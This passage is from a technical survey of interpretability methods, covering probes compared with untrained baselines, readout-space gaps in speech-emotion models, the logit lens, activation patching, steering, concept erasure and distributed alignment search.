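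Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, could check the probes against a known algorithm. She trained small transformers to read a whole number n, digit by digit, and write the next term T(n) of its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. Some runs used base 8, in which 173 is written 255 and its next term, 520, is written 1010. The remainder of 173 on division by 8 is its last digit, 5, but the first digit of the answer depends on carries from all three digits.

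| Source of the states | Remainder on division by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits, no network | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

A perfect score on the remainder is therefore not evidence of learning. The score on the first digit does show learning, but comparing it with chance would overstate how much, because random layers already reach 0.852. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance on all of these states, including the untrained encoder's, so a shuffled-label control would not have caught the error.

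A similar check on Pythia-160M, a small language model, gave a mixed result. When the model's weights were random, probes recovered the remainder on division by 8 perfectly and two harder remainders with accuracies between 0.73 and 0.94. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, probes recovered the harder remainders perfectly too.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one can't reveal learning when the untrained network already scores at the ceiling. A model that has mastered the Collatz task must respond to whether n is even, since that decides which formula applies. But a probe for this property already scores 1.000 on the untrained encoder, so the trained encoder can't score higher. When the two match, the probe has found no evidence of learning. A match also suggests that the model didn't learn the property if it is hard to decode from random layers. If it is easy to decode, only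 an intervention on the hidden states can show whether the model uses it.

The same baseline, an untrained copy of the model, can also explain why one layer seems better than another. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* reports that the largest advantage of an intermediate layer that remained after proper selection was 0.202. The untrained copy of that model showed the same rise, so the advantage came from the architecture.

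### When a failed probe is evidence

A failed probe can mean that the model hasn't learned the distinction, that the information was never in the input, that the probe was too weak or in the wrong place, or that there were too few items. Three results together make the best explanation that the information is in the input but the model hasn't learned the distinction.

The first is success on the input test, by any method that shows the distinction is still present in the input the model receives. In *FactoryBench*, the probe on the untrained network provides this without a separate test. It identified the type of fault about half the time from six options, so the recordings contained at least part of the answer.

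The second is that probes fail across the whole model. At every layer, probes on the last position, on averages over positions, and with learned attention over positions should all do no better than on the untrained network, and at least one family of probes should be nonlinear. The test set also needs enough items to detect a modest effect. By the sample-size formula for accuracy, 61 independent items give an 80% chance of detecting a score only if it is at least about 18 points from a fixed 50%. With 151 items, the required difference is about 11 points. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends reporting a failure on too small a set as underpowered, not as a negative result. On the type of fault, *FactoryBench* therefore rules out a large benefit from training but not a small one.

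The third result is that the model can learn the distinction from labeled examples and apply it to new groups. This shows that the architecture can extract the information from the input as presented, which rules out cases such as ciphertext, where more training would not help. If training fails, the result is inconclusive, because the cause may be too few examples or a poor learning rate.

### Whether training teaches or exposes

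The obvious objection to the third result is that the model may already have had the skill, and training on labels only brought it out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) improves capabilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. It also cites work in which fine-tuning hid a capability that simple changes to the model could restore. If these findings are typical, success after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the model lacked before.

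The number of examples the model needs is better evidence than its final score. Eight yes/no labels carry at most 8 bits, enough to choose among 256 rules. If a model goes from chance to high accuracy on new items after eight examples, it must have started with a strong preference for a small set of rules that included the right one. High accuracy after 50,000 examples doesn't support that conclusion.

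To measure whether a trained Collatz model had learned the distinction, Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze its encoder, attached a new decoder (the part that writes the answer), and trained only the decoder. She did the same with a random encoder and also trained a complete model from scratch.

| Training integers | Trained encoder, frozen | Random encoder, frozen | Whole model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
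| 1,000 | 96% | 27% | 37% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first row gives accuracy after 18,000 steps and the second after 4,000. With 1,000 integers, the trained encoder did far better than the random one. With 50,000, the random encoder did slightly better, so a test of only that condition would have shown no sign of the earlier learning. All these runs used the same learning rate, and the trained encoder had seen only numbers shorter than those in the larger set, which may have held it back a little.

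Linear probes showed the same pattern. A probe on the trained encoder could read the first digit of the answer after a few hundred labeled integers, while a probe on the random encoder was less accurate at every number of labels tested. For the remainder on division by 8, both probes needed about the same number of labels. A learning curve for the distinction being tested can therefore show a benefit from earlier training that is not visible in final accuracy.

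The random network is a less useful comparison for language models than it was here. A random network has to learn to process language before it can learn to judge an argument, so a pretrained model will beat it on almost any text task, even one with a new distinction. A fairer control is to train the same pretrained model on a second distinction of similar difficulty that it can't have learned already, such as an invented rule about the same texts. If the model learns the real distinction from far fewer labels than the invented one, pretraining probably taught it something specific to the real distinction.

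A model may learn the distinction from fewer examples than it would need from scratch, even if it did not already know it. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a two-layer network a feature entirely absent from pretraining with fewer examples than learning the whole task from scratch would take, because features from pretraining cover the rest of the task. The theorem may not describe large language models, but it shows that fast learning does not always imply prior knowledge.

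Studies of real models support a difference in learning speed but do not establish its cause. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a language model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data on terms for which it had shown some latent knowledge before training, but it was still learning others through the twentieth. The researchers suggest that training shifts probability towards codes that were already plausible to the model, but they call this speculative because they looked only at learning curves.

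Description length can measure how much information the labels had to supply. Voita and Titov take the online total, subtract the bits needed to encode the labels with the fully trained probe, and treat the difference as the description length of the probe itself. The same subtraction works for fine-tuning. Suppose 1,000 labels take 120 bits to encode as one model learns and 900 bits as another does, and each fully trained model could encode them in 50. The labels supplied about 70 bits to the first model and about 850 to the second. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal theory for separating teaching from elicitation, its term for bringing out an existing ability. No agreed number of bits separates the two, so the measure is most useful for comparing a real distinction with a control.

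Repeating the probes during fine-tuning provides evidence that the learning curve does not. If the probes fail everywhere at the start and succeed as accuracy rises, the model has probably formed a new representation. If they already succeeded and barely change, training more likely connected existing information to the answer. This test also needs an untrained baseline. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on the Collatz task went from 0 to at least 97% within 500 steps of fine-tuning, and before the first step a probe could already recover the last digit of the answer perfectly. However, the last two digits of the input determine that digit, so a probe might also recover it from an untrained network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not probe an untrained network of the same size.

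Copies of the model saved earlier in training should also be probed, because a model may partly learn the distinction and then lose it. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), training image models on class names alone raised a measure of semantic ability on new material from about 13.9 to peaks between 15.6 and 17.7, but the gain didn't last. If only the final copy of such a model were probed, it would wrongly appear never to have learned any of the distinction.

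## Measuring what is lost between the hidden state and the answer

If a probe does clearly better on a trained model than on an untrained one, but the trained model's margins still don't separate the classes, the model has learned something about the distinction but loses it before the answer. That information should have reached the answer through the readout pathway, meaning the positions, layers and directions that carry information there.

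A distinction can fail to affect the answer through this pathway for three reasons. Its direction is wrong if it is in the last hidden state but doesn't change the answer options' scores relative to each other. Its position is wrong if the model represents it at the input tokens but attention never carries it to the token from which the model predicts the answer. Its depth is wrong if it forms after the layers that need it have run. For example, suppose the model has to give the birth date of a certain film's director. If layers 15 to 20 retrieve birth dates and the model identifies the director only at layer 25, a probe at layer 25 will find the director, but the model can no longer look up the date.

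### The readout space

Direction is the easiest of these to measure because the output head's weights are known, so one can compute exactly which directions have no effect. In a task with two answers, only the direction u affects the margin. In the earlier toy case, u was (0.5, −1, 2), so adding (2, 1, 0) to the hidden state left the margin unchanged.

A question with four options has four logits, but the choice among the options depends only on the differences between them, and three differences determine the rest. Peng and Nuchged take the output-head rows for the four option letters and subtract the fourth row from each of the others. The three resulting rows form a table C, and the readout space consists of every direction that one can build by adding multiples of those rows. Any final hidden state then splits into two parts:

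h = h_inside + h_outside, where C h_outside = 0

If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and there are four answer options, the readout space has 3 dimensions. The other 4,093 can't change which option scores highest, but they can raise or lower all four scores together, which matters if the model can output some other token.

This split is exact only for the final hidden state at the answer position. At an earlier layer, information outside the readout space may still affect the answer, because later layers can move it into that space.

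### Four accuracies at one token

Peng and Nuchged used this geometry to measure where five speech models lose information about emotion. The models heard acted recordings and chose the letter for happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings were 4,900 clips from 91 speakers in the CREMA-D corpus and 10,073 clips from 10 speakers in VESUS. Each clip came with four prompts, which together paired every emotion with every letter once. At the first answer token, the researchers recorded the emitted letter, the option logits and the hidden state, and computed four accuracies from these.

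| Accuracy | What chooses the emotion | Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| A_gen | The model, generating freely | 0.279 |
| A_opt | The highest of the four option logits | 0.279 |
| A_aff | A trained linear classifier that receives only the three logit differences | 0.354 |
| A_state | A trained linear classifier that receives the full hidden state | 0.722 |

They tested both classifiers on speakers absent from the training data. The distance from the first accuracy to the last is the sum of three gaps:

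A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_aff − A_opt) + (A_state − A_aff)

The identity is exact because A_opt and A_aff cancel. The first term, the endpoint gap, covers replies in the wrong format. The second, the decision-rule gap, is what a better rule could gain from the same option logits. The third, the readout-coverage gap, is what a classifier gains when it also receives the rest of the hidden state.

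For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, the sum is 0.443 = 0.000 + 0.075 + 0.368, so 83% of the loss is in readout coverage. Even a classifier trained on its option logits gets only 35.4% of the recordings right, which means that moving the cut-offs between options can't repair most of the deficit. Other models lose information elsewhere:

| Model and corpus | A_gen | Decision-rule gap | Readout-coverage gap | A_state |
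|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 0.259 | 0.026 | 0.280 | 0.566 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 0.279 | 0.075 | 0.368 | 0.722 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.399 | 0.186 | 0.272 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.703 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.959 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 0.906 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.949 |

Only Phi-4-MM was close to chance. Across all ten combinations of model and corpus, A_gen averaged 0.474 and A_state averaged 0.752. The decision-rule gap and the readout-coverage gap were both reliably above zero in every combination, so a model can have both problems at once.

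The measured endpoint gap was practically zero throughout, but only because the researchers checked which tokens each model emits. Audio-Flamingo-3 puts all its probability on tokens that join the letter to a parenthesis, so reading the logits of bare letters would have measured tokens it never produces.

The two classifiers behind the readout-coverage gap have unequal inputs, since one receives thousands of numbers and the other receives only three. Peng and Nuchged therefore call it a gap in performance, not a measurement of geometry. They ruled out two simpler explanations. A small neural network on the same three logit differences raised Phi-4-MM's figure only from 0.354 to 0.376, so the linear form of the classifier wasn't the main obstacle. Tuning both classifiers in the same way changed the gap by at most 0.016 in any condition.

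### A correction without labels

Part of the decision-rule gap comes from a steady preference for certain options, which is the four-way version of a misplaced cut-off. To remove it, Peng and Nuchged averaged the model's probability for each option over all the recordings, without using the emotion labels. If p̂_k is the average for option k, they add this amount to its logit:

b_k = −log p̂_k + (the mean of log p̂ over the four options)

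Averages of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10 give additions of −1.05, −0.26, +0.66 and +0.66. The method assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were here, and it requires a batch of recordings from the same source. The model generates as usual after the first answer token, so the test measures whether its actual replies improve.

They improved in all ten conditions, by between 1.0 and 13.9 points, which recovered 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D rose from 27.9% to 31.9%. The results were within 0.6 points of the accuracies the researchers had computed beforehand from the stored logits. The small gain for Phi-4-MM is expected from the decomposition, because the correction changes only the option logits and most of this model's deficit is in the rest of the state.

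### Comparing spaces of equal size

Peng and Nuchged compared spaces with three dimensions each to check whether the readout-coverage gap was simply due to the larger number of inputs. They used training speakers to choose a layer between one and four below the top. One space was the readout space. Another consisted of three random directions outside it, and they averaged the results over 20 draws because single draws varied considerably. For a third, they fitted a classifier to the part of the state outside the readout and kept the classifier's three most important directions.

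| Model and corpus | Readout space | Random directions outside | Selected directions outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.890 | 0.618 | 0.949 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.602 | 0.467 | 0.823 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.668 |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 0.259 | 0.277 | 0.481 |

The fair comparison is between the readout space and the random directions, since neither depends on the emotion labels. In Phi-4-MM, the directions that decide the answer carried hardly more information about emotion than three random directions. The directions in the last column were chosen using the labels, so their result can't show that the space outside the readout contains more information about emotion than the readout space does. But it does show that three well-chosen directions are enough to classify emotion in new speakers, so the high A_state doesn't depend on having thousands of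 inputs.

### Swapping in another recording's state

None of these accuracies establishes whether the outside information affects the answer. To test this, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They ran the model on one recording, the receiver, and replaced part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from the other, the donor:

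h_new = h_receiver + P(h_donor − h_receiver)

P keeps only the component in a chosen space. For this test the spaces had four dimensions, because free generation also depends on the overall level of the option logits. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Model and corpus | Readout directions | Selected directions outside | Random directions outside | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
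| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 33.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 27.4% |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 13.6% |

In all ten conditions, replacing the selected outside directions changed at most 2.1 percentage points more answers than replacing random ones. It reliably moved answers to the donor's emotion only in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by 1.1 points. A small edit doesn't explain the weak effect there, because the outside edit was 2.23 times as large as the readout edit.

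In the last column, replacing the whole state changed far more of Audio-Flamingo-3's answers than replacing the readout directions alone, so the few remaining layers responded strongly to something outside the readout space. The experiment therefore shows only that the answer hardly depends on four particular directions from which a classifier can read emotion.

Replacing Phi-4-MM's whole state on CREMA-D raised the share of answers that changed to the donor's emotion by only 4.6 points. This small increase is weak evidence that the model doesn't use emotion, because a perfect swap would at best reproduce the model's own answer to the donor, which is right only about 28% of the time. Comparing how often answers change is more informative for a model at chance, because replacing the whole state clearly affected that rate and the selected directions had no effect on it.

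The effect of the replacement also depends on the layer. Peng and Nuchged repeated it at eight depths in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D. At layer 20, replacing either the readout directions or the selected outside directions changed 1.4% of answers to the donor's emotion. At layer 31, near the top, replacing the readout directions changed 49.8% of answers, compared with 0.6% for the outside directions. The outside edit at layer 20 also raised the logit of the donor's emotion relative to the other options by 0.19 on average, usually too little to change the answer, so some information outside the readout space did reach the output through later layers. Peng and Nuchged suggest that middle layers use emotion information in several directions and later layers concentrate it in a few, but they observed this pattern in only one model and one corpus.

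### How much of the signal is loudness?

A probe on acted speech can succeed by measuring simple acoustic properties. In CREMA-D, loudness alone separates sad clips from angry ones with an AUC of 0.98. Peng and Nuchged computed ten simple descriptors of each clip, including duration, pitch and loudness, and trained a classifier on them without a language model. It scored 0.640 on CREMA-D, almost as high as the 0.668 from Phi-4-MM's selected directions.

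They then removed from the selected directions whatever the descriptors could predict. Phi-4-MM's accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 0.668 to 0.413, and to 0.347 after a stronger removal with twenty descriptors and a nonlinear method. Chance is 0.25, so some useful information remained, but much less than the original score suggests. Setting every clip to the same overall loudness only lowered accuracy to 0.655, but this doesn't change pitch or how loudness varies within a clip.

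Removing the descriptors may also remove information about emotion. People express anger partly by being loud, so a hidden state that represents anger well will also predict loudness. The controls therefore can't distinguish a representation of emotion from a record of the sound. Peng and Nuchged also don't report an untrained-network baseline. Phi-4-MM's hidden state clearly contains information that its answers don't use, but the model may have merely preserved acoustic cues rather than learned to recognize emotion. Under the definitions used here, "unread" is a provisional diagnosis for this model, and "unlearned" is still possible.

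### The logit lens

Researchers often use the logit lens to look for an answer in a model's middle layers. They take the hidden state from a middle layer, apply the final normalization and output head directly to it, and read the resulting logits. If these favor the right answer, that layer already holds the answer in a form the output head can read.

A failure of the logit lens at an intermediate layer means much less than a success. Suppose again that u is (0.5, −1, 2), and that layer 20 adds (2, 1, 0) to the state for valid arguments and subtracts it for invalid ones. This doesn't change the margin, so the logit lens at layer 20 doesn't separate the classes, although a linear probe separates them easily. Layer 25 then adds or subtracts (0, 0, 1), depending on which change layer 20 made. This moves the final margin by +2 or −2, and if nothing else affects the margin, the model answers every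 item correctly. The lens failed at layer 20 because the model had not yet converted the information into the output head's directions. At the last layer no further conversion can happen, so if the lens fails there, the final margin itself doesn't separate the classes.

The lens is even less sensitive to directions that the output head barely amplifies. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) ranks the directions in the hidden state by how strongly the output head responds to them and studies the weakest 5%, which is 205 directions in the two models it examines most closely. These directions have almost no immediate effect on any token's logit.

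In one experiment, the models received 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which they normally copy almost perfectly. The researchers swapped the weakly read components between different sequences, over four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero when the first of the four layers was anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. A control that edited more strongly read directions, and did the same damage to ordinary text prediction, left most of the copying intact.

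In another experiment, Qwen3-8B was given passages that contradicted well-known facts, and it favored the passage's answer on 88% of items in one dataset. Shuffling the weakly read components among text positions in layers 20 to 23 cut this to 22%, while the control edit cut it to 81%. On yes/no questions about cities, asked without a passage, the shuffle lowered the model's score only from 100% to 99%. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fell from 83% to 65% on the same passages.

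Information at a middle layer can therefore be almost unreadable by the output head and still determine the answer through the layers above. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region most closely tied to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width. Interventions on the much larger remainder showed that the model still needed it to generate text. A direction's distance from the readout is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, except at the very end of the network.

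### Causal questions

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report that a linear probe succeeds on text where the models' answers fail. They asked models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters yes/no questions about short causal stories that contradict common knowledge, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted the probe on stories that agree with common knowledge and tested it, without refitting, on 80 that contradict it.

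The probe was right on at least 96.9% of the contrary items in every model, while the models' own answers were right on 35.0% to 52.5%. The logit lens at the probe's layer reached only 50.0% to 58.3%. "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the items, so label imbalance doesn't explain the low accuracy. A misplaced cut-off is also unlikely to explain it, because Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the scores, barely helped the one model with reported results for it.

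Following common knowledge doesn't fully explain the chance scores either, because common knowledge always gives the wrong answer on these items. A model that relied on it every time would score 0%.

Each question had a counterfactual partner that swapped cause and effect, so "Does A cause B?" became "Does B cause A?" Ding and Zhang required the probe's output to change between partners. They also required two comparison directions to do no better than chance, one drawn at random and one obtained in the same way as the probe's but from stories with meaningless names.

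The researchers also tested whether the model depends on the direction. They removed the direction found on commonsense stories in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much the next-token probabilities still differed between 30 prompts and their partners. This shrank the difference by 96.3%, while removing the one found on the meaningless stories shrank it by 31.7% and removing a random one changed it by 0.7%. The output therefore depends on the commonsense direction, but moving the state along it shifted yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so it doesn't control the answer by itself.

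Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question, so they rely more on a second set of items, which separates a direct cause from a shared cause and from mere correlation. On those items, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's yes/no answers were both right every time. The better-controlled items therefore support the claim that the model encodes causal direction, but they don't reproduce the gap between the probe and the answer.

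On the contrary stories, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 98.8% of the time when it chose between A and B, with each letter standing for one causal direction. The second question may be easier because it doesn't ask the model to affirm something that contradicts common knowledge. Still, the result shows that the model can express the causal direction in its answer when the options name that direction. A chance score on one question format is therefore not evidence that the information has no route to the output.

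### Numbers that arrive too late

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did much worse, although linear probes at the last token of the question usually identified the larger number.

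| Model | Answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 96.44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 98.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 93.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 98.88% |

Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence that Mistral-7B's hidden states contain information its answers don't use. First, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B almost always answered with the second number, so a constant preference may be hiding a margin that does separate the items. The study's main comparison doesn't include the AUC of that margin. Second, the models answered after seeing one worked example, while the probes used hidden states from a prompt without one. The example may have changed the hidden states as well as the answers, so a fair comparison would use the same prompt for both, as Peng and Nuchged did.

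Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the model makes the comparison too late. Probes recovered the sizes of the individual numbers only after several layers, and which number was larger only after more layers. The model has to answer with the larger number itself, rather than a word such as "first", so after the last position encodes which number is larger, attention in a later layer still has to copy that number's digits from earlier in the prompt. If the comparison finishes near the final layer, few layers remain to do this.

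Their evidence for this conjecture is that models whose probes did better in the first three layers also answered more accurately. This correlation comes from only seven models, and better models may be better at both. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer the questions, which raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. The average rose to 94.8% when the training objective also included the error of a probe placed 90% of the way up the network. With this addition, Mistral-7B had the largest proportional reduction in errors, as its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 99.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.6 points.

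Better representations thus seem to help most models answer, but this doesn't establish that the original failures happened because the representations formed too late in the network. Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses its representations to answer, and the researchers didn't alter hidden states during a run. Copying the late state into an earlier layer of the same model would test the conjecture more directly.

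### Input positions and answer positions

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared the information at input and answer positions on five yes/no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, contained a stereotype, made sense, fitted common knowledge, or correctly described a character's situation in a story. The researchers put the instructions before or after the text, or replaced them with four labeled examples, and fitted separate probes to the text tokens and the reply tokens.

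Accuracy averaged about 63% to 66% with instructions, so these models were not at chance. Across models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and answer accuracy was 0.62 for probes at the reply and −0.15 for probes at the text. Changing the prompt moved probe accuracy by up to 2.2 points at the reply, compared with 0.7 at the text. A model can therefore hold much the same information about a sentence under several prompts but answer better under some than others.

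The correlation at the reply may be high partly because the probe can read the answer the model has already given. This could happen if the averaged states include the position of the emitted "yes" or "no", in which case the probe would partly agree with the model's behavior by construction. Consistent with this explanation, the probe agreed most with the model's answers in the early layers, where the state is still close to the vector for the token itself. Peng and Nuchged avoided the problem by using the state that predicts the answer token, before the model emits it.

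Waldis and colleagues also stopped later tokens from attending to the instructions. Blocking only the text tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points, so the models hardly needed the instructions while reading the text. Blocking all later tokens lowered their accuracy by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the text and 3.0 at the reply.

The 58-point drop would leave the models far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes/no task. Since the scoring required an exact "yes" or "no", most of this loss probably came from models no longer replying in that form. The intervention shows that the reply depends on the instructions, but it doesn't isolate a failure to carry the judgment from the text to the answer.

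When a model scores at chance, probing both the input positions and the last position of the prompt helps locate where the information is lost. If only the probe on the input succeeds, the information probably never reached the last position. If both succeed, the loss comes later, because of either the direction that encodes the information or the layer where it appears.

### From image to language

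Vision-language models have an additional step at which information can be lost. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and an adapter, often a single linear map, converts them into inputs for a language model. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that such models may fail on basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic because of the language model, even where the encoder's representations are adequate. If so, a probe on the encoder would succeed on distinctions that the full system gets wrong.

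Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that vision-language models can fail because separately trained image and text models arrange concepts too differently for a linear map to convert one arrangement into the other. In their data, two street scenes had an image similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, but a caption similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds showed the reverse, with a caption similarity of 0.97 and an image similarity of −0.06.

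Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest of 746 concepts. It was more than 75% of the time for text models, but less than 45% for image models. Since a linear map preserves such relations, an analogy that holds in one space and fails in the other rules out an exact linear map between them. They attribute the mismatch to differences in what images and text contain, so they expect it to persist in larger models.

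They report two consequences for complete vision-language models. A model can fail to recognize a concept that both its encoder and its language model represent, if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. Models built from better-aligned components also showed fewer of several known visual failures. The first result is closer to a diagnosis, because it ties the failure to something the researchers controlled. The second is only a correlation, since the better-aligned components may also be better in other ways.

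Misalignment of the whole space also doesn't show whether a particular distinction is lost. An adapter that distorts most concepts may still preserve the one difference needed to tell whether two circles overlap. Probing on both sides of the adapter can help to check this, just as classifiers before and after an audio encoder can help to show whether the encoder lost a distinction. If probes still succeed after the adapter, the next step is to compare the language model's hidden states with those of an untrained copy. The path from the hidden states to the answer is the next thing to test only if probes do better on the trained model than on the copy.

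## Changing the hidden state to test whether information is used

If a probe finds the target distinction in a model's hidden states but the model's answers are at chance, the model may not be using the distinction or may be using it badly, and the probe doesn't show which. Suppose two models judge whether arguments are valid. In both, one number in the hidden state, v, is +1 for valid arguments and −1 for invalid ones, so a probe separates the classes perfectly. Model A's margin is always 0.5. Model B's margin is 0.5 + v for arguments about animals and 0.5 − v for arguments about plants.

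| Argument | Margin in model A | Margin in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, about animals | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Invalid, about animals | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Valid, about plants | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Invalid, about plants | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Models A and B both score 50% and have a margin AUC of 0.5, but an intervention, which changes a hidden state during a run, can distinguish them. Reversing the sign of v leaves A's margin at 0.5, whereas it moves B's margin by 2 and reverses B's answer on every item, so only A fits the definition of "unread".

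### Replacing a state

Peng and Nuchged copied all or part of one recording's hidden state into the run on another, which is an example of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, uses a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer towards "Paris", that state carries information that can change the answer.

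To test a target distinction, the donor and receiver should differ in nothing else, like a valid conclusion and its foil. Replacing the whole state transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. To test a single direction d, of length 1, one transfers only the component along it:

h_new = h_receiver + [d · (h_donor − h_receiver)] d

This can work well when a model does use the direction. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of how models track a changing situation, tested Qwen3-8B on 120 held-out pairs. At the final token, transferring only the component along the average within-pair difference had about the same effect as replacing the whole state, while transferring components along random directions had no effect. The experiment also passed two checks. Transferring the component along each pair's own difference reproduced the whole-state result, as it must, because the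 two states differ only along that direction. Replacing the last-layer state at the token that stated the fact had no effect, because no later attention could carry the change to the answer.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, usually a direction w multiplied by a chosen strength. Researchers often use a probe's weights as w, but the best direction for detecting a distinction may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers. Validity raises the first by 1, and sentence length raises or lowers both together. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore raise the first number and lower the second, even though validity affects only the first.

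Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from a probe that cancels such variation to the mean difference, the vector from one class's average state to the other's. They scaled the edits so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. If steering along a probe's weights fails, it therefore makes sense to try the mean difference before concluding that the model doesn't use the distinction.

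The labels used to find the direction matter too. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether models' answers were right. The models failed on almost all contradictions and succeeded on entailments, so the probes may instead have detected which answer the model was about to give. For a model at chance, one should fit the direction to the true class rather than to whether the model was right.

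### Erasing a direction

Amnesic probing removes a property from the hidden states and measures how the model's behavior changes. The original version, from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020), fits a linear probe for the property, removes the probe's direction from every state, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict the property. This can remove many directions, including some that the model needs for other purposes.

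Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023), makes the average hidden state the same for both classes while changing the states as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. Logistic regression can then do no better than ignore the state. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction between the two averages. Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear probe can find, and later layers might still use that information.

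*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared these methods. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure, so the original procedure's damage in those cases was not good evidence that the model needed the property. This didn't happen with LEACE or mean projection. The researchers also gave the correct labels back to the edited models. Performance recovered more after LEACE or mean projection, which suggests that these methods had removed less other information along with the property.

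### Learning which subspace to replace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction or subspace without a probe, so that copying the hidden state's component along it from a donor makes the model give the answer implied by the donor's value. A common score is the share of pairs on which this happens.

DAS searches for a direction with a large effect, so it can find an effect that the model never produces on its own. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the margin equals the second. The donor's first number is 1 higher than the receiver's, and their second numbers are equal. Replacing the receiver's whole state with the donor's doesn't change the margin. But the two states differ by 0.71 along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), so transferring that component adds 0.5 to each of the receiver's numbers and raises the margin by 0.5.

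In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a language model, for both single directions and 100-dimensional subspaces. They say the edit activates a dormant pathway, because it changes a part of the state that can affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. Wu and colleagues dispute that interpretation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that such excess effects were common when they compared learned directions with whole-state replacement in fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the whole final hidden state moves the margin exactly to the donor's. Directions that DAS learned with its usual training objective typically moved it 1.64 to 3.00 times as far, depending on the model. Directions trained instead to match the effect of the whole state came within about 3% of it, so most of the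 excess came from the training objective.

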